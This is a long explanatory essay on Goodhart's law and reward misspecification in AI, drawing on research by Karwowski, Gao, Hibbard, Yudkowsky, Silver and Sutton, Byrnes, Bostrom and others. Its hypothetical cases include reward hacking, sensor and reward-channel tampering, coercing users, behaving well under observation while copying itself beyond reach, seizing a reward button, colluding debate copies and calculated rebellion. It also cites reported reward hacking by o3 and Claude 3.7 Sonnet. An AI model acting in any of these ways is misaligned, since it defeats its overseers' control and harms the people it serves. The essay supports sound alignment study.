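*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation that requires neither heavy tails nor a learned reward model. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The agent's possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the behaviour in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face.

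A two-dimensional case has the same structure. An assistant can spend up to seven minutes on each booking, searching for a better room or reassuring the guest. Each minute of searching adds 3 points to both the true value and the score. Each minute of reassurance adds 1 point to the true value and 4 to the score.

| Stage of training | Minutes searching | Minutes reassuring | Score | True value |
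| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 3 | 4 | 25 | 13 |
| End | 0 | 7 | 28 | 7 |

At first the assistant has unused time, so training increases both activities, in the ratio 3 to 4, and the true value rises with the score. Once the seven minutes are full, the assistant can raise the score only by replacing searching with reassurance. Each minute replaced adds 1 point to the score and takes 2 points from the true value. The measure is the same throughout, but by this stage no remaining change would improve both the score and the true value.

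In simulations of small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising a proxy led to a drop in true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. A drop was more likely when the proxy's direction was further from the true reward's and when they optimised harder. There was no drop in the other four-fifths of cases, so optimising an imperfect proxy does not always end badly.

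The geometry also shows when to stop. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is at most θ, then a step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction can't reduce the true reward as long as

φ + θ ≤ 90°

In the example, the two rewards are about 35° apart. Training first follows the proxy exactly, so φ is 0° and the step is safe. When training starts swapping minutes, φ is about 82°, and 82 + 35 is well over 90, so training should stop when the time runs out. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping early on geometric grounds can avoid the drop altogether.

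Stopping leaves the assistant at a true value of 13, whereas seven minutes of searching would raise it to 21. The rule also has to allow for the worst case, so a designer who knew only that the angle was at most 35° would have to stop even if continuing would help. For example, if a minute of reassurance were really worth 3.5 points, the true value would rise from 23 to 24.5 during the swap.

### What a designer needs to know

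To use that rule, a designer needs a limit on θ, which can't come from the reviews because they are the proxy. The drift penalty has the same difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. It made the chatbot settle sooner but gave no better gold score for the same drift, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Either remedy can bring the chatbot to the peak if the developers know where the peak is, which Gao and colleagues could see because they had a gold model.

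A booking company would need an independent measurement. It could save 20 versions of the assistant during training and have inspectors check 200 bookings made by each. If the inspectors' marks have a standard deviation of one star, each version's average will have a standard error of 0.07 stars, which is accurate enough to reveal a drop of a quarter of a star. Picking the version with the best average again favours versions with lucky errors, but with only 20 versions the winner's average will overstate its quality by at most about 0.13 stars. If the company trained the assistant on the inspectors' marks, the marks would become another proxy.

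Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements of the chatbot's latest replies. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score. The gain from each further round shrinks, from 0.69 × β × d for the second to less than 0.1 × β × d for the eleventh. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

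Kwa and colleagues suggest capping the reward to guard against heavy-tailed errors. This is easy for bookings, since no hotel is a thousand times better than another, and the site could stop counting reviews after a hotel's first few hundred. But a cap does harm where extreme outcomes are real. Their example is a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if the reward penalised it no more than a moderate one. So the designer has to know whether the extreme scores are errors before setting a cap.

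Ordinary testing may not reveal a rare fault in the measure. A fault that occurs in one output in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a sample of 30,000, but a well-optimised system may still find it. The smooth curves could also mislead. Gao and colleagues expect that the curves may break down once a model can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

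## Whether a highly capable AI would fake or seize the measurement

A system that searches through hotels or replies finds errors in its score by chance. A more capable system could create such errors by staging what a sensor sees or changing what the sensor reports. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether a very intelligent AI would do this to a measure of human happiness or health. Some expect it to, because faking a high score is often easier than earning one. Others answer that such a system would be far too intelligent to confuse a fake with the real thing.

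Both sides write about what an AI "wants". Here, an AI wants an outcome if it picks plans it predicts will bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

### Happiness as a reward

In a 2001 article, Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested first teaching fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the finished recogniser into much more intelligent machines as their basic values. People's happiness would reinforce whatever such a machine had been doing, and their unhappiness would discourage it.

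In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard argues that rewarding machines for human happiness is safer than giving them rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Every set of rules has ambiguities that somebody must settle. If the machine settles them, the rules protect nobody, and if people do, the problems of a machine much more intelligent than they are will soon overwhelm them. Rewarding happiness leaves people to judge their own interests, which Hibbard compares to democracy.

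In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list that a drug would satisfy this goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He warned that the plan would appear to work until the AI was able to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that grabbing at immediate rewards has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine simulates the world to predict the long-term results of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, friends, freedom and enough to eat, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth, milk and smiles and grows richer as it learns more about her. He added that he loved to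 hear happiness in his wife's voice, but nothing he knew about the world suggested drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

A machine that maximizes a person's total happiness over a year would avoid some drugs. Suppose a drug raises her happiness to 10 points a day for a month, after which addiction keeps it at 2 for the rest of the year. The total is 970 points, while an ordinary good life at 7 points a day gives 2,555. But a drug that kept her at 10 all year would give 3,650, and a machine with a better simulation of the world would be more likely to discover it.

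Hibbard's example of his wife is weaker than it seems. He listens to her voice to learn whether she is happy, so he would lose her if he replaced her with a recording, but a machine rewarded only for the sound would lose no reward by making that swap. The baby is a better example, because it shows that a learner with crude rewards can come to care about a person. It doesn't show that every intelligent learner will, since babies may be born with other drives that help.

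### Telling faces apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether a powerful AI with Hibbard's recogniser built in would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Two draft papers* (2006), an email thread about the chapter, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

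This answer doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry, which is that the AI might put both faces in the group of things it has learned to pursue. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agrees that a superintelligence could tell the faces apart. Any program can, because the pictures have different pixels.

In Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), designers train an AI on a few examples, labeling three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The AI later encounters a molecular smiley face. A rule that counts only living faces would exclude it, while a rule that counts anything shaped like a smile would include it. Both rules fit all the training labels, so the labels don't determine which one the AI learns.

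The number of rules that fit the labelled examples is usually enormous. Yudkowsky uses the example of black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and a rule can include or exclude each one, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. With four-pixel images, there are only 16 possible images and 65,536 possible rules. If someone labels ten of those images, 64 rules still fit every label, and they disagree about the other six. A learning program has to favour some rules over others, and its design determines which.

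Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. They trained it on half of their 200 photographs, and it then sorted the other half perfectly. When the US Army tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test didn't reveal this because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training ones.

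Hibbard's recogniser would face a similar gap between training and use. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can mark one as wrong. Yudkowsky's first reply in *Two draft papers* (2006) adds that once it can make them, correction comes too late, because a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs a few people's frowns. A commenter on *Magical Categories* suggests that the AI might also plan for this. It could get far more smiles by manufacturing them later than by pleasing its programmers, so it would have a reason to behave well, and even to claim that it understood what the programmers meant, until it no longer needed them.

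Hibbard's best reply, in his last message in *Two draft papers* (2006), is that people also learn categories from a limited number of examples, yet agree well enough to understand each other. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories will learn to do so. Some cases will remain ambiguous, but a molecular smiley face won't be one of them, because almost everyone agrees that it isn't a human being.

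By then Hibbard had given up on a fixed recogniser, and he wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article. His 2004 design had two learning processes. One learned to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised corrected it by agreeing or disagreeing. The other learned how to act, with people's happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, since tiny loudspeakers repeating "Yes! Good job!" could supply the agreement.

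The two-part design helps if people see mistakes early. As long as the machine recognises only real people, they will object when it first proposes to count a loudspeaker as one of them. But if it made the mistake out of sight and came to recognise ten billion loudspeakers, they would outnumber real people in deciding who counts as human.

Hibbard fairly objected that he had never proposed using a network like the one in the tank story. He had left the learning method open because nobody knew which method would produce intelligence. Yudkowsky replied, also fairly, that leaving the method unspecified can't solve a problem that affects the known methods.

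### Understanding happiness and pursuing it

The harder problem is whether an AI's reward would depend on its understanding of happiness, though much of this argument is about whether it would understand happiness at all. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argues that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agrees that it could, but replies that "capability does not imply motivation".

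Hibbard has the better case on understanding. Current chatbots can easily explain why a smiley face isn't a happy person. *Magical Categories* also ridicules the idea of training a neural network to play chess on winning and losing sequences of moves. That ridicule now looks misplaced, because programs such as AlphaZero have since learned to play superbly with neural networks trained on their own games, though they also search ahead through possible moves.

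A defender of Hibbard argues in a later forum discussion that Muehlhauser's reply doesn't apply to the original proposal. Hibbard wanted designers to train the recogniser first and make its output the AI's goal from the beginning, rather than expect the AI to discover human values by itself and then decide to care about them. The plan therefore depends on how good a recogniser they can make before the AI becomes too powerful to correct. The defender thinks deep learning has improved the prospects, but he still doubts that the plan would work as written.

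His opponent replies that a recogniser learns from people's labels, which include their mistakes. The best way to predict the labels may be to learn what looks happy to the people who wrote them. If each of them watched a video for 15 seconds, the recogniser could give its highest score to any scene that looks happy for 15 seconds. An AI pursuing such scenes would have a reason to get good at staging them. The smiley faces are then less likely, but the underlying problem remains, because convincing actors would score just as well.

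Even with a perfect recogniser, happiness may not be the right goal. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has learned exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles, and that wires people's faces into permanent ones. Hibbard wanted the AI to pursue each person's long-term happiness instead, and tried to block some obvious shortcuts. For example, an unhappy person's death can raise average happiness. If nine people score 8 out of 10 and one scores 2, the average rises from 7.4 to 8 if the unhappy person dies. In 2006 Hibbard suggested giving the dead the lowest possible score, which here would lower the average to 7.2.

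By 2012 Hibbard thought any summary of human values a person could write would be inaccurate, and he wanted machines to learn those values statistically, much as they learn language. He worried less about an AI that misunderstood people than about one that accurately served a few wealthy and powerful people. A recogniser that worked perfectly would increase that danger if its owners decided whose faces it monitored.

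### Heart rate, sleep and steps

A more recent proposal replaces the face with ordinary measurements. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect AI agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by acting and seeing what happens, rather than by learning from human data. They point out that many quantities could serve as rewards, such as profits, exam results, energy use and health data.

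Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that changes with the user's goal, because users couldn't direct an assistant whose reward was one fixed quantity. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward as a single number. That number might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps if she asked to get fitter, or be her exam result if she asked to learn Spanish. She could also report how satisfied she was, and the network would use her reports to adjust how it chose and combined the measurements.

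This gives the system two levels. At the lower level, the agent tries to raise the current combination of measurements. At the upper level, the system changes that combination to improve the user's reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small number of reports can guide a large amount of learning. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also want people's feedback to come from consequences, such as how a cake tastes or how someone feels after a workout, which is better than asking someone to approve a plan she has only read about.

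Suppose a fitness assistant starts with the score

score = a × thousands of steps + b × hours of sleep

with a and b both equal to 1. It finds that nagging the user to walk late into the night scores better than suggesting an afternoon walk. She complains, and the upper level changes a to 0.4 and b to 2.

| What the assistant does | Recorded steps | Recorded sleep | Score before the complaint | Score after it |
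| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests an afternoon walk | 8,000 | 8 hours | 16 | 19.2 |
| Nags her late into the night | 20,000 | 5 hours | 25 | 18 |
| Straps her tracker to a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 hours | 108 | 56 |

The two-level scheme lets the user's complaint correct the nagging, as intended, but the paint shaker still scores far higher. That example comes from Byrnes (2025), *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which also describes an AI that drugs the user to improve her sleep record and one that forces her into endless cardio training on pain of death. Byrnes, who works full-time on making this kind of AI safe, argues that the proposed reward would encourage such behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent.

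### Why adjusting the reward may not help

Silver and Sutton could answer that the user will notice her tracker on the paint shaker and complain again. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver makes a similar point about the thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. He argues that a system that aimed to support human well-being would notice people's distress as the paperclips piled up and change what it was optimising. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that much research remains.

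Byrnes replies that the upper level has the same weakness as the lower one. An AI whose reward depends on the user's feedback can gain by forcing her to give good feedback, and one whose reward depends on signs of distress and happiness can gain by forcing or altering people to show less distress and more happiness. Byrnes admits that he has to guess how the two levels would fit together, because Silver and Sutton's description is vague. He pictures two big buttons, marked "good" and "bad", that set the weights on a hundred measurements, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He argues that if a powerful agent would do something terrible under every possible set of weights, a clever way of choosing among them can't help.

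Byrnes supports the word "every" in his claim with examples and a challenge to write down a reward he can't defeat, but he doesn't prove it. The claim is clearly too strong for a weak assistant, since the adjusted weights in the fitness example do produce good advice as long as the assistant can't tamper with the tracker. But his claim is about agents that can plan far ahead in the real world, and the scheme does seem to have no defense against them, because enough fake steps can make up for a low weight on recorded steps as long as that weight is positive.

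Developers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time and to produce profitable products, but to fail once an agent can foresee the intervention and plan around it. Such an agent might behave well under observation while copying itself somewhere the developers can't reach. If he is right, years of successful corrections are poor evidence about what happens once agents can plan this way.

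Byrnes considers a few fixes. Developers could reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, which would leave the agent little time to profit from seizing control. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over years, and Byrnes reluctantly agrees that the most capable systems will probably need to. Developers could add a rule against each new trick, but the agent would then look for the next best one. They could also try to stop the agent from acting on its goals, but it would resist and grow more capable over time. Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one.

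Byrnes doesn't apply his bleakest conclusions to chatbots, which learn much of their behaviour by imitating people. He expects agents trained mainly by reward to lack the social instincts that make most humans care about each other. He argues that these instincts come from a part of the brain's reward system that nobody yet understands well enough to copy. That would explain why Hibbard's baby grows up to love its mother, while a machine with the same simple rewards might not.

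Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes responded there. Byrnes has continued to argue the point in later posts, including *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026).

### From the body to the reward channel

In Byrnes's examples, the AI interferes with the measurement at different points, and a defence that works at one point may be useless at another. For the fitness assistant, data passes from the user's body to the tracker, then to a stored record, and finally to the number used in training.

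| What the AI changes | Example | Would a heart-rate monitor reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's behaviour | It forces her to exercise | No, because she really is exercising |
| What the tracker detects | It straps the tracker to a paint shaker | Yes, because her pulse stays low |
| The stored record | It adds steps to the database | Only if the AI can't also change the record of her pulse |
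| The reward channel | It sets its own reward to the maximum | No, because the reward no longer depends on any reading |

Forced exercise is reward hacking without tampering. Every reading is accurate, so better sensors and secure records don't prevent it. The other three are signal tampering, and the last is wireheading in the usual sense. Extra sensors make tampering harder because the AI has to fake several readings that agree with each other. This also makes honest work relatively more attractive, at least until the AI can access the place where all the readings are collected.

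A system's incentive to tamper depends on how much it could gain as well as how hard the tampering is. Suppose an assistant can earn 52 units of reward in a year by honest work, or try to seize the reward channel and collect a million. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is above 52 in a million, or about one in 19,000. If total reward were capped at 60 units, the chance would have to be above about 87%.

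Another defence is to base the goal on the AI's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. In the 2012 dialogue, Hibbard acknowledges that other researchers had found problems with agents that maximise a reward sent from outside, but says that defining the goal differently can avoid them. A good enough film of a happy guest would fool a camera, but an AI that put up the film would know that the room was empty. If its goal were for happy guests to exist, it would have no reason to fool the camera. Designers would still have to specify which part of the AI's model of the world represents a happy guest, and if they got that wrong, mannequins would again satisfy the goal.

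### The reward button

A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that companies will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an AI researcher that writes papers that look good but are wrong is not much use. On this view, nobody could build very capable systems without learning how to specify what they want. Byrnes replies that for many profitable tasks, people can wait to give the reward until they are sure the result is good.

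Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* describes a future AI that plans and keeps learning as a human brain does. Its developers connect its reward to a physical button. They let it learn about the world, turn down its other rewards, such as curiosity, and then press the button a few times while it watches on video. Because the press is easy to see and always comes just before the reward, the AI learns to want people to press the button. Byrnes thinks a handful of presses would be enough, since one delicious meal can make someone plan to return to a restaurant.

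The developers can then offer to press the button in exchange for work. In Byrnes's example, they give the AI an account containing $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, they wait a year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other foul play. The developers need to recognise bad behaviour once it is discovered, but they don't need to understand how the AI made the money.

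Byrnes calls rewarding an AI with button presses a terrible plan, but expects people to try it. The method works only while the AI can't steal the button, or threaten or manipulate the people who press it. After that, the AI might force people to press the button forever, or build a robot to press it and get rid of anyone who could interfere. Even before then, the method fails for work that people can't judge. If people offered a press for a good AI safety plan, the AI would only need to convince them that its plan was good, and experts already disagree about which plans would work. People could have two copies of the AI debate a plan, but both copies would gain by cooperating to seize the button.

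Byrnes quotes a more careful version from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rewards are secret codes that the operators can destroy if the AI rebels. The first code gives the AI 99% of its maximum possible satisfaction, and the second gives it 99% of what remains. Suppose an AI that loses the next code gets nothing. Cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum if it carries less than a 1% risk of losing the code. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98 if it carries at least a 2% risk, even if success brings complete satisfaction. The AI should therefore cooperate, though the margin is very thin.

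The margin disappears if the AI doubts that people will keep their word. With a 5% chance that the operators won't deliver the reward, cooperation is worth at most 0.95, and a rebellion with a 2% risk of failure looks better. Bostrom raises this problem himself. Byrnes adds that developers can't simply install a goal with such convenient numbers, because an AI's goals come from its training. He considers the codes slightly better than a button on a wall.

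### Whether a trained system would want reward

All these schemes assume that an AI trained with a reward will come to want the reward, or at least the thing that delivers it. Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this doesn't have to happen. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* summarises his argument with the example of a person who presses a reward button each time an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens whatever the agent was just doing and thinking, so the agent may come to value putting rubbish in the bin. If it later got the chance to press the button itself, it might refuse, because the press could change what it values.

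Byrnes accepts that this can happen. The kind of AI he has in mind chooses plans using learned estimates of how good each would be, and the reward only corrects those estimates afterwards. A person can likewise refuse a highly rewarding drug because the thought of addiction puts her off. Byrnes takes Turner to be arguing that an AI won't inevitably want the button. That is compatible with his own claim, which is only that developers could make an AI want it if they tried.

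Good behaviour in training can't establish what goal a system has. Three versions of the booking assistant could earn the same high ratings and then act differently once they had access to the site's database.

| What the assistant has come to want | During training | With access to the ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guests who have a good stay | Books good hotels | Leaves the ratings alone |
| Guests who press five stars | Books good hotels | Leaves the ratings alone, but may pressure guests |
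| A high number in the database | Books good hotels | Changes the number |

Developers could try to produce the first version by hiding the button. In Byrnes's setup, they pause the AI after it sends an email, read the email and send the reward straight to its learning system before restarting it. The AI never sees anyone react, so sending a good email would just feel satisfying, as food does to a hungry person. A commenter finds this promising because the AI might form lasting values around the work before discovering the button.

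Byrnes still expects it to go wrong, because the people reading the emails can reward only what they notice. The AI would learn to value seeming to do the task, and to avoid getting caught rather than avoid misconduct. Punishing pupils for cheating is similarly uncertain, since some come to think that cheating is wrong and others wait until the teacher leaves the room. Nobody can yet reliably predict which lesson a powerful AI would learn, and Byrnes concedes that it is always hard to know how a learned goal will carry over to new situations.

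Another commenter doubts that even the exposed button would produce a stable desire. Addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, and a more intelligent AI might generalise from the button to something stranger, such as the internal state that a press causes. Byrnes answers that his AI would have no competing desires and would keep learning, so if it started pressing other red buttons, it would get no reward and soon lose interest. This answer is reasonable for mistakes the AI can make and then unlearn, but an AI that rewrote its own learning system might never unlearn its mistake.

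An AI that wants reward might be safer for a while. One commenter suggests that if it cared only about its score on the current task, it would have less reason to scheme for distant goals, and developers could focus on guarding the score.

Reward hacking by existing models doesn't show whether they are pursuing a high score or have picked up a habit that training happened to reward. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as signs that even a little reinforcement learning can make reward hacking common. Byrnes thought that o3's dishonesty came from a minor fault in its training, and that OpenAI would soon fix it without any new ideas.

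## What a satisfaction score leaves out

Suppose an assistant has none of the faults described so far. Its users rate it honestly, it flatters nobody, and it does not tamper with the records. For one user, an 80-year-old widower, it does the shopping, answers letters and provides company, and he gives it five stars every week. His daughter used to ring each evening to help with these things. Now the assistant answers her questions, so she rings once a month, and he assumes she is busy.

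A man's five-star rating accurately records his satisfaction, but it is weaker evidence that his life is going well, and it contains no information about his daughter.

### Pleasure, satisfaction, preference and welfare

Four things that people sometimes call "happiness" come apart in his case.

| Measure | Meaning | The widower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentary pleasure | How someone feels now | High |
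| Reported satisfaction | How someone judges things when asked | High |
| Informed preference | What someone would choose knowing the relevant facts | He would probably want his daughter's calls back |
| Welfare | How well someone's life is going for them | Disputed |

Philosophers dispute the last row because they disagree about what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, the person in that row is doing well. Robert Nozick challenged that view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that gives people any experience they want. The user floats in a tank, convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. If Nozick is right, an AI could put everyone in such machines and collect perfect, sincere ratings while still failing them.

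People may also refuse because they prefer the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's argument. But others chose to leave, and a satisfaction score does not count their wish for a real life.

*Happiness*, a section of the online textbook AI Safety Book, describes two other views of welfare. The first is that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. The second is that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A life devoted to one's community may then be better than one spent counting blades of grass, even if the grass-counter is happier. A designer who maximises satisfaction has sided against this second view, perhaps unknowingly.

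Satisfaction also changes as people get used to things. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8 and the paralysed people 3.0. The study was small, and later research that followed people for years found that adaptation to serious disability is often incomplete. But when a score does recover, it can mean either that someone has found new ways to live well or that he has stopped expecting much. If the widower was miserable for a year after he stopped going out and then got used to it, this year's ratings would show no loss.

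Researchers have also trained models to estimate wellbeing from written scenarios. One such model assigns a score of −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger, which Amazon's Alexa once suggested to a ten-year-old as a challenge. The model could therefore prevent some obvious harm. But it learned from people's ratings of how pleasant each scenario sounded, and a description of the widower's week would probably sound pleasant unless it mentioned the phone calls.

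### Those who can't leave a review

Unlike unhappy users who stay silent, some of those affected by an assistant can't review it at all. A toddler can't rate a babysitting app, but her parents can, and they may rate it highly because it keeps her quiet with videos all afternoon. Hens are affected by which eggs a shopping assistant orders, but they can't review it either. Bystanders such as a user's relatives could write reviews, but the company invites only users.

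A company could appoint people to speak for these groups, or use sensors to look for distress in toddlers and hens, but someone would still have to weigh a hen's distress against the price of eggs.

Future people can't leave reviews or have their satisfaction measured. The AI Safety Book lists how much weight to give their happiness among the questions a designer of a wellbeing measure must answer. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm in 100 years would count for about 5% as much as the same harm today. A score based only on present users' reviews gives that future harm no weight, except to the extent that those users care about it.

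In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) describes a case from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Eighteenth-century German foresters replaced mixed forest with rows of timber trees, and timber production rose. The undergrowth disappeared, along with the animals, mushrooms and insects that depended on it. The soil then deteriorated, and disease and storms did more damage. These effects became visible only after several generations, so high satisfaction scores from buyers of the first harvests would have given no warning of them.

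### Why omitted things shrink

The foresters cleared the undergrowth, and the mushrooms with it, because it occupied land that could grow timber. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this pattern mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designer gives the AI a proxy that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

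They prove that if the AI settles on a state that maximises such a proxy, every ignored attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the AI could raise the score by moving a little of the resource from it to an attribute in the proxy.

For the widower, let a be satisfaction and b independence, meaning how much of his life he can still run himself. The assistant can spend its effort on doing things for him or on helping him do them, so that

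a + b = 100

V = √a + √b

The square roots mean that each extra point helps less when he already has a lot. The assistant's score is a alone.

| Satisfaction a (the score) | Independence b | True value V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the assistant improves his life. A company that checked at 50 could truthfully report that its measure worked. Going from 20 to 21 raises V by about 0.05, but going from 99 to 100 lowers it by 0.95, because he loses the last of his independence for satisfaction he hardly needs.

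Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that counts only revenue and engagement will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. When the feed started with high diversity and wellbeing, they found that the system eventually lost true value whichever two attributes it counted.

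Their second theorem is stronger. Under two conditions, maximising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or terrible, so that no gain in satisfaction can make up for an unlimited loss of independence. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. The widower's case doesn't meet these conditions, because his independence stops at zero and V never drops below 10.

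In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the first condition excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. His more useful condition is that some attribute the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they started. The widower's case meets this condition, since he starts at 13.4 and can have at most 10 without independence.

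The starting point therefore matters. If he had begun with 20 points of each and the other 60 unused, V would have been 8.9. Maximising satisfaction would then have helped him by raising V to 10, though this is well short of the possible 14.1. Neth also acknowledges that these results cover only where optimisation ends up, not how soon it does harm.

### Proxies that include everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding independence to the score may not be enough. They study "tradeoff proxies", which increase with everything people value but may weigh those things differently than people do. If the assistant maximised 3√a + √b, it would choose a = 90 and b = 10, where V is 12.6. If it maximised 2a + b, it would choose a = 100 and b = 0, even though each point of independence would add to its score.

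They prove that such a proxy can lead to a bad outcome exactly when that outcome lies on the frontier, the set of states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The worst point on the widower's frontier has a value of 10, so no proxy of this kind can leave him below that once the assistant has fully optimised it. If every point on the frontier were acceptable, every such proxy would be safe. A proxy can lead to the worst possible outcome only when the range of possible states has an unusual shape.

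Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that match people's judgments about nearly every state of the world. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. If a proxy matches people's judgments about the other three settings but scores the collision highest, maximizing it causes the collision. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a proxy could be right about 99.9999% of them and still lead to a collision. If people consider some settings perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about more of them, because it must also undervalue every perfect one to rank the collision first. In a world that varies continuously, a disastrous proxy exists however strict the test of agreement is, because its error can be confined to a tiny region around the worst possible state.

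These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned, so the spikes are mainly a reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as a guarantee. The tradeoff result is more worrying for satisfaction scores, because giving satisfaction too much weight is an ordinary mistake.

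### When people adopt the score as their own

So far the widower's values have stayed the same while the assistant changed his life. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how a score can change the values themselves. He tells of two friends on a European holiday who skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners to meet their daily step goals. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that when people with rich and subtle values meet a simplified version of them, "the simplified version takes over".

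This goes beyond responding to incentives. When *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools, schools had to pursue a higher ranking to keep donations and applicants. But according to research that Nguyen cites, most prospective students also came to care about the ranking itself, whereas earlier students had asked what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Someone isn't captured if she uses a step counter for a few months and then asks whether she feels better, because she can still drop the measure.

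Nguyen mainly objects that a standard measure isn't tailored to any particular person. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the usual difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and enjoyed himself. People adjust their values by noticing how it feels to live by them, and someone who adopts a ready-made score skips that step.

A better score wouldn't necessarily help, because large organisations need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. England once measured land in hides, the amount that would support a family, so a hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. Only local people could judge how much land a family needed. Distant officials preferred the acre, which is easier to compare but is a poorer guide to whether a family can live on the land. A satisfaction score that a company averages over millions of users has the same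 limitation.

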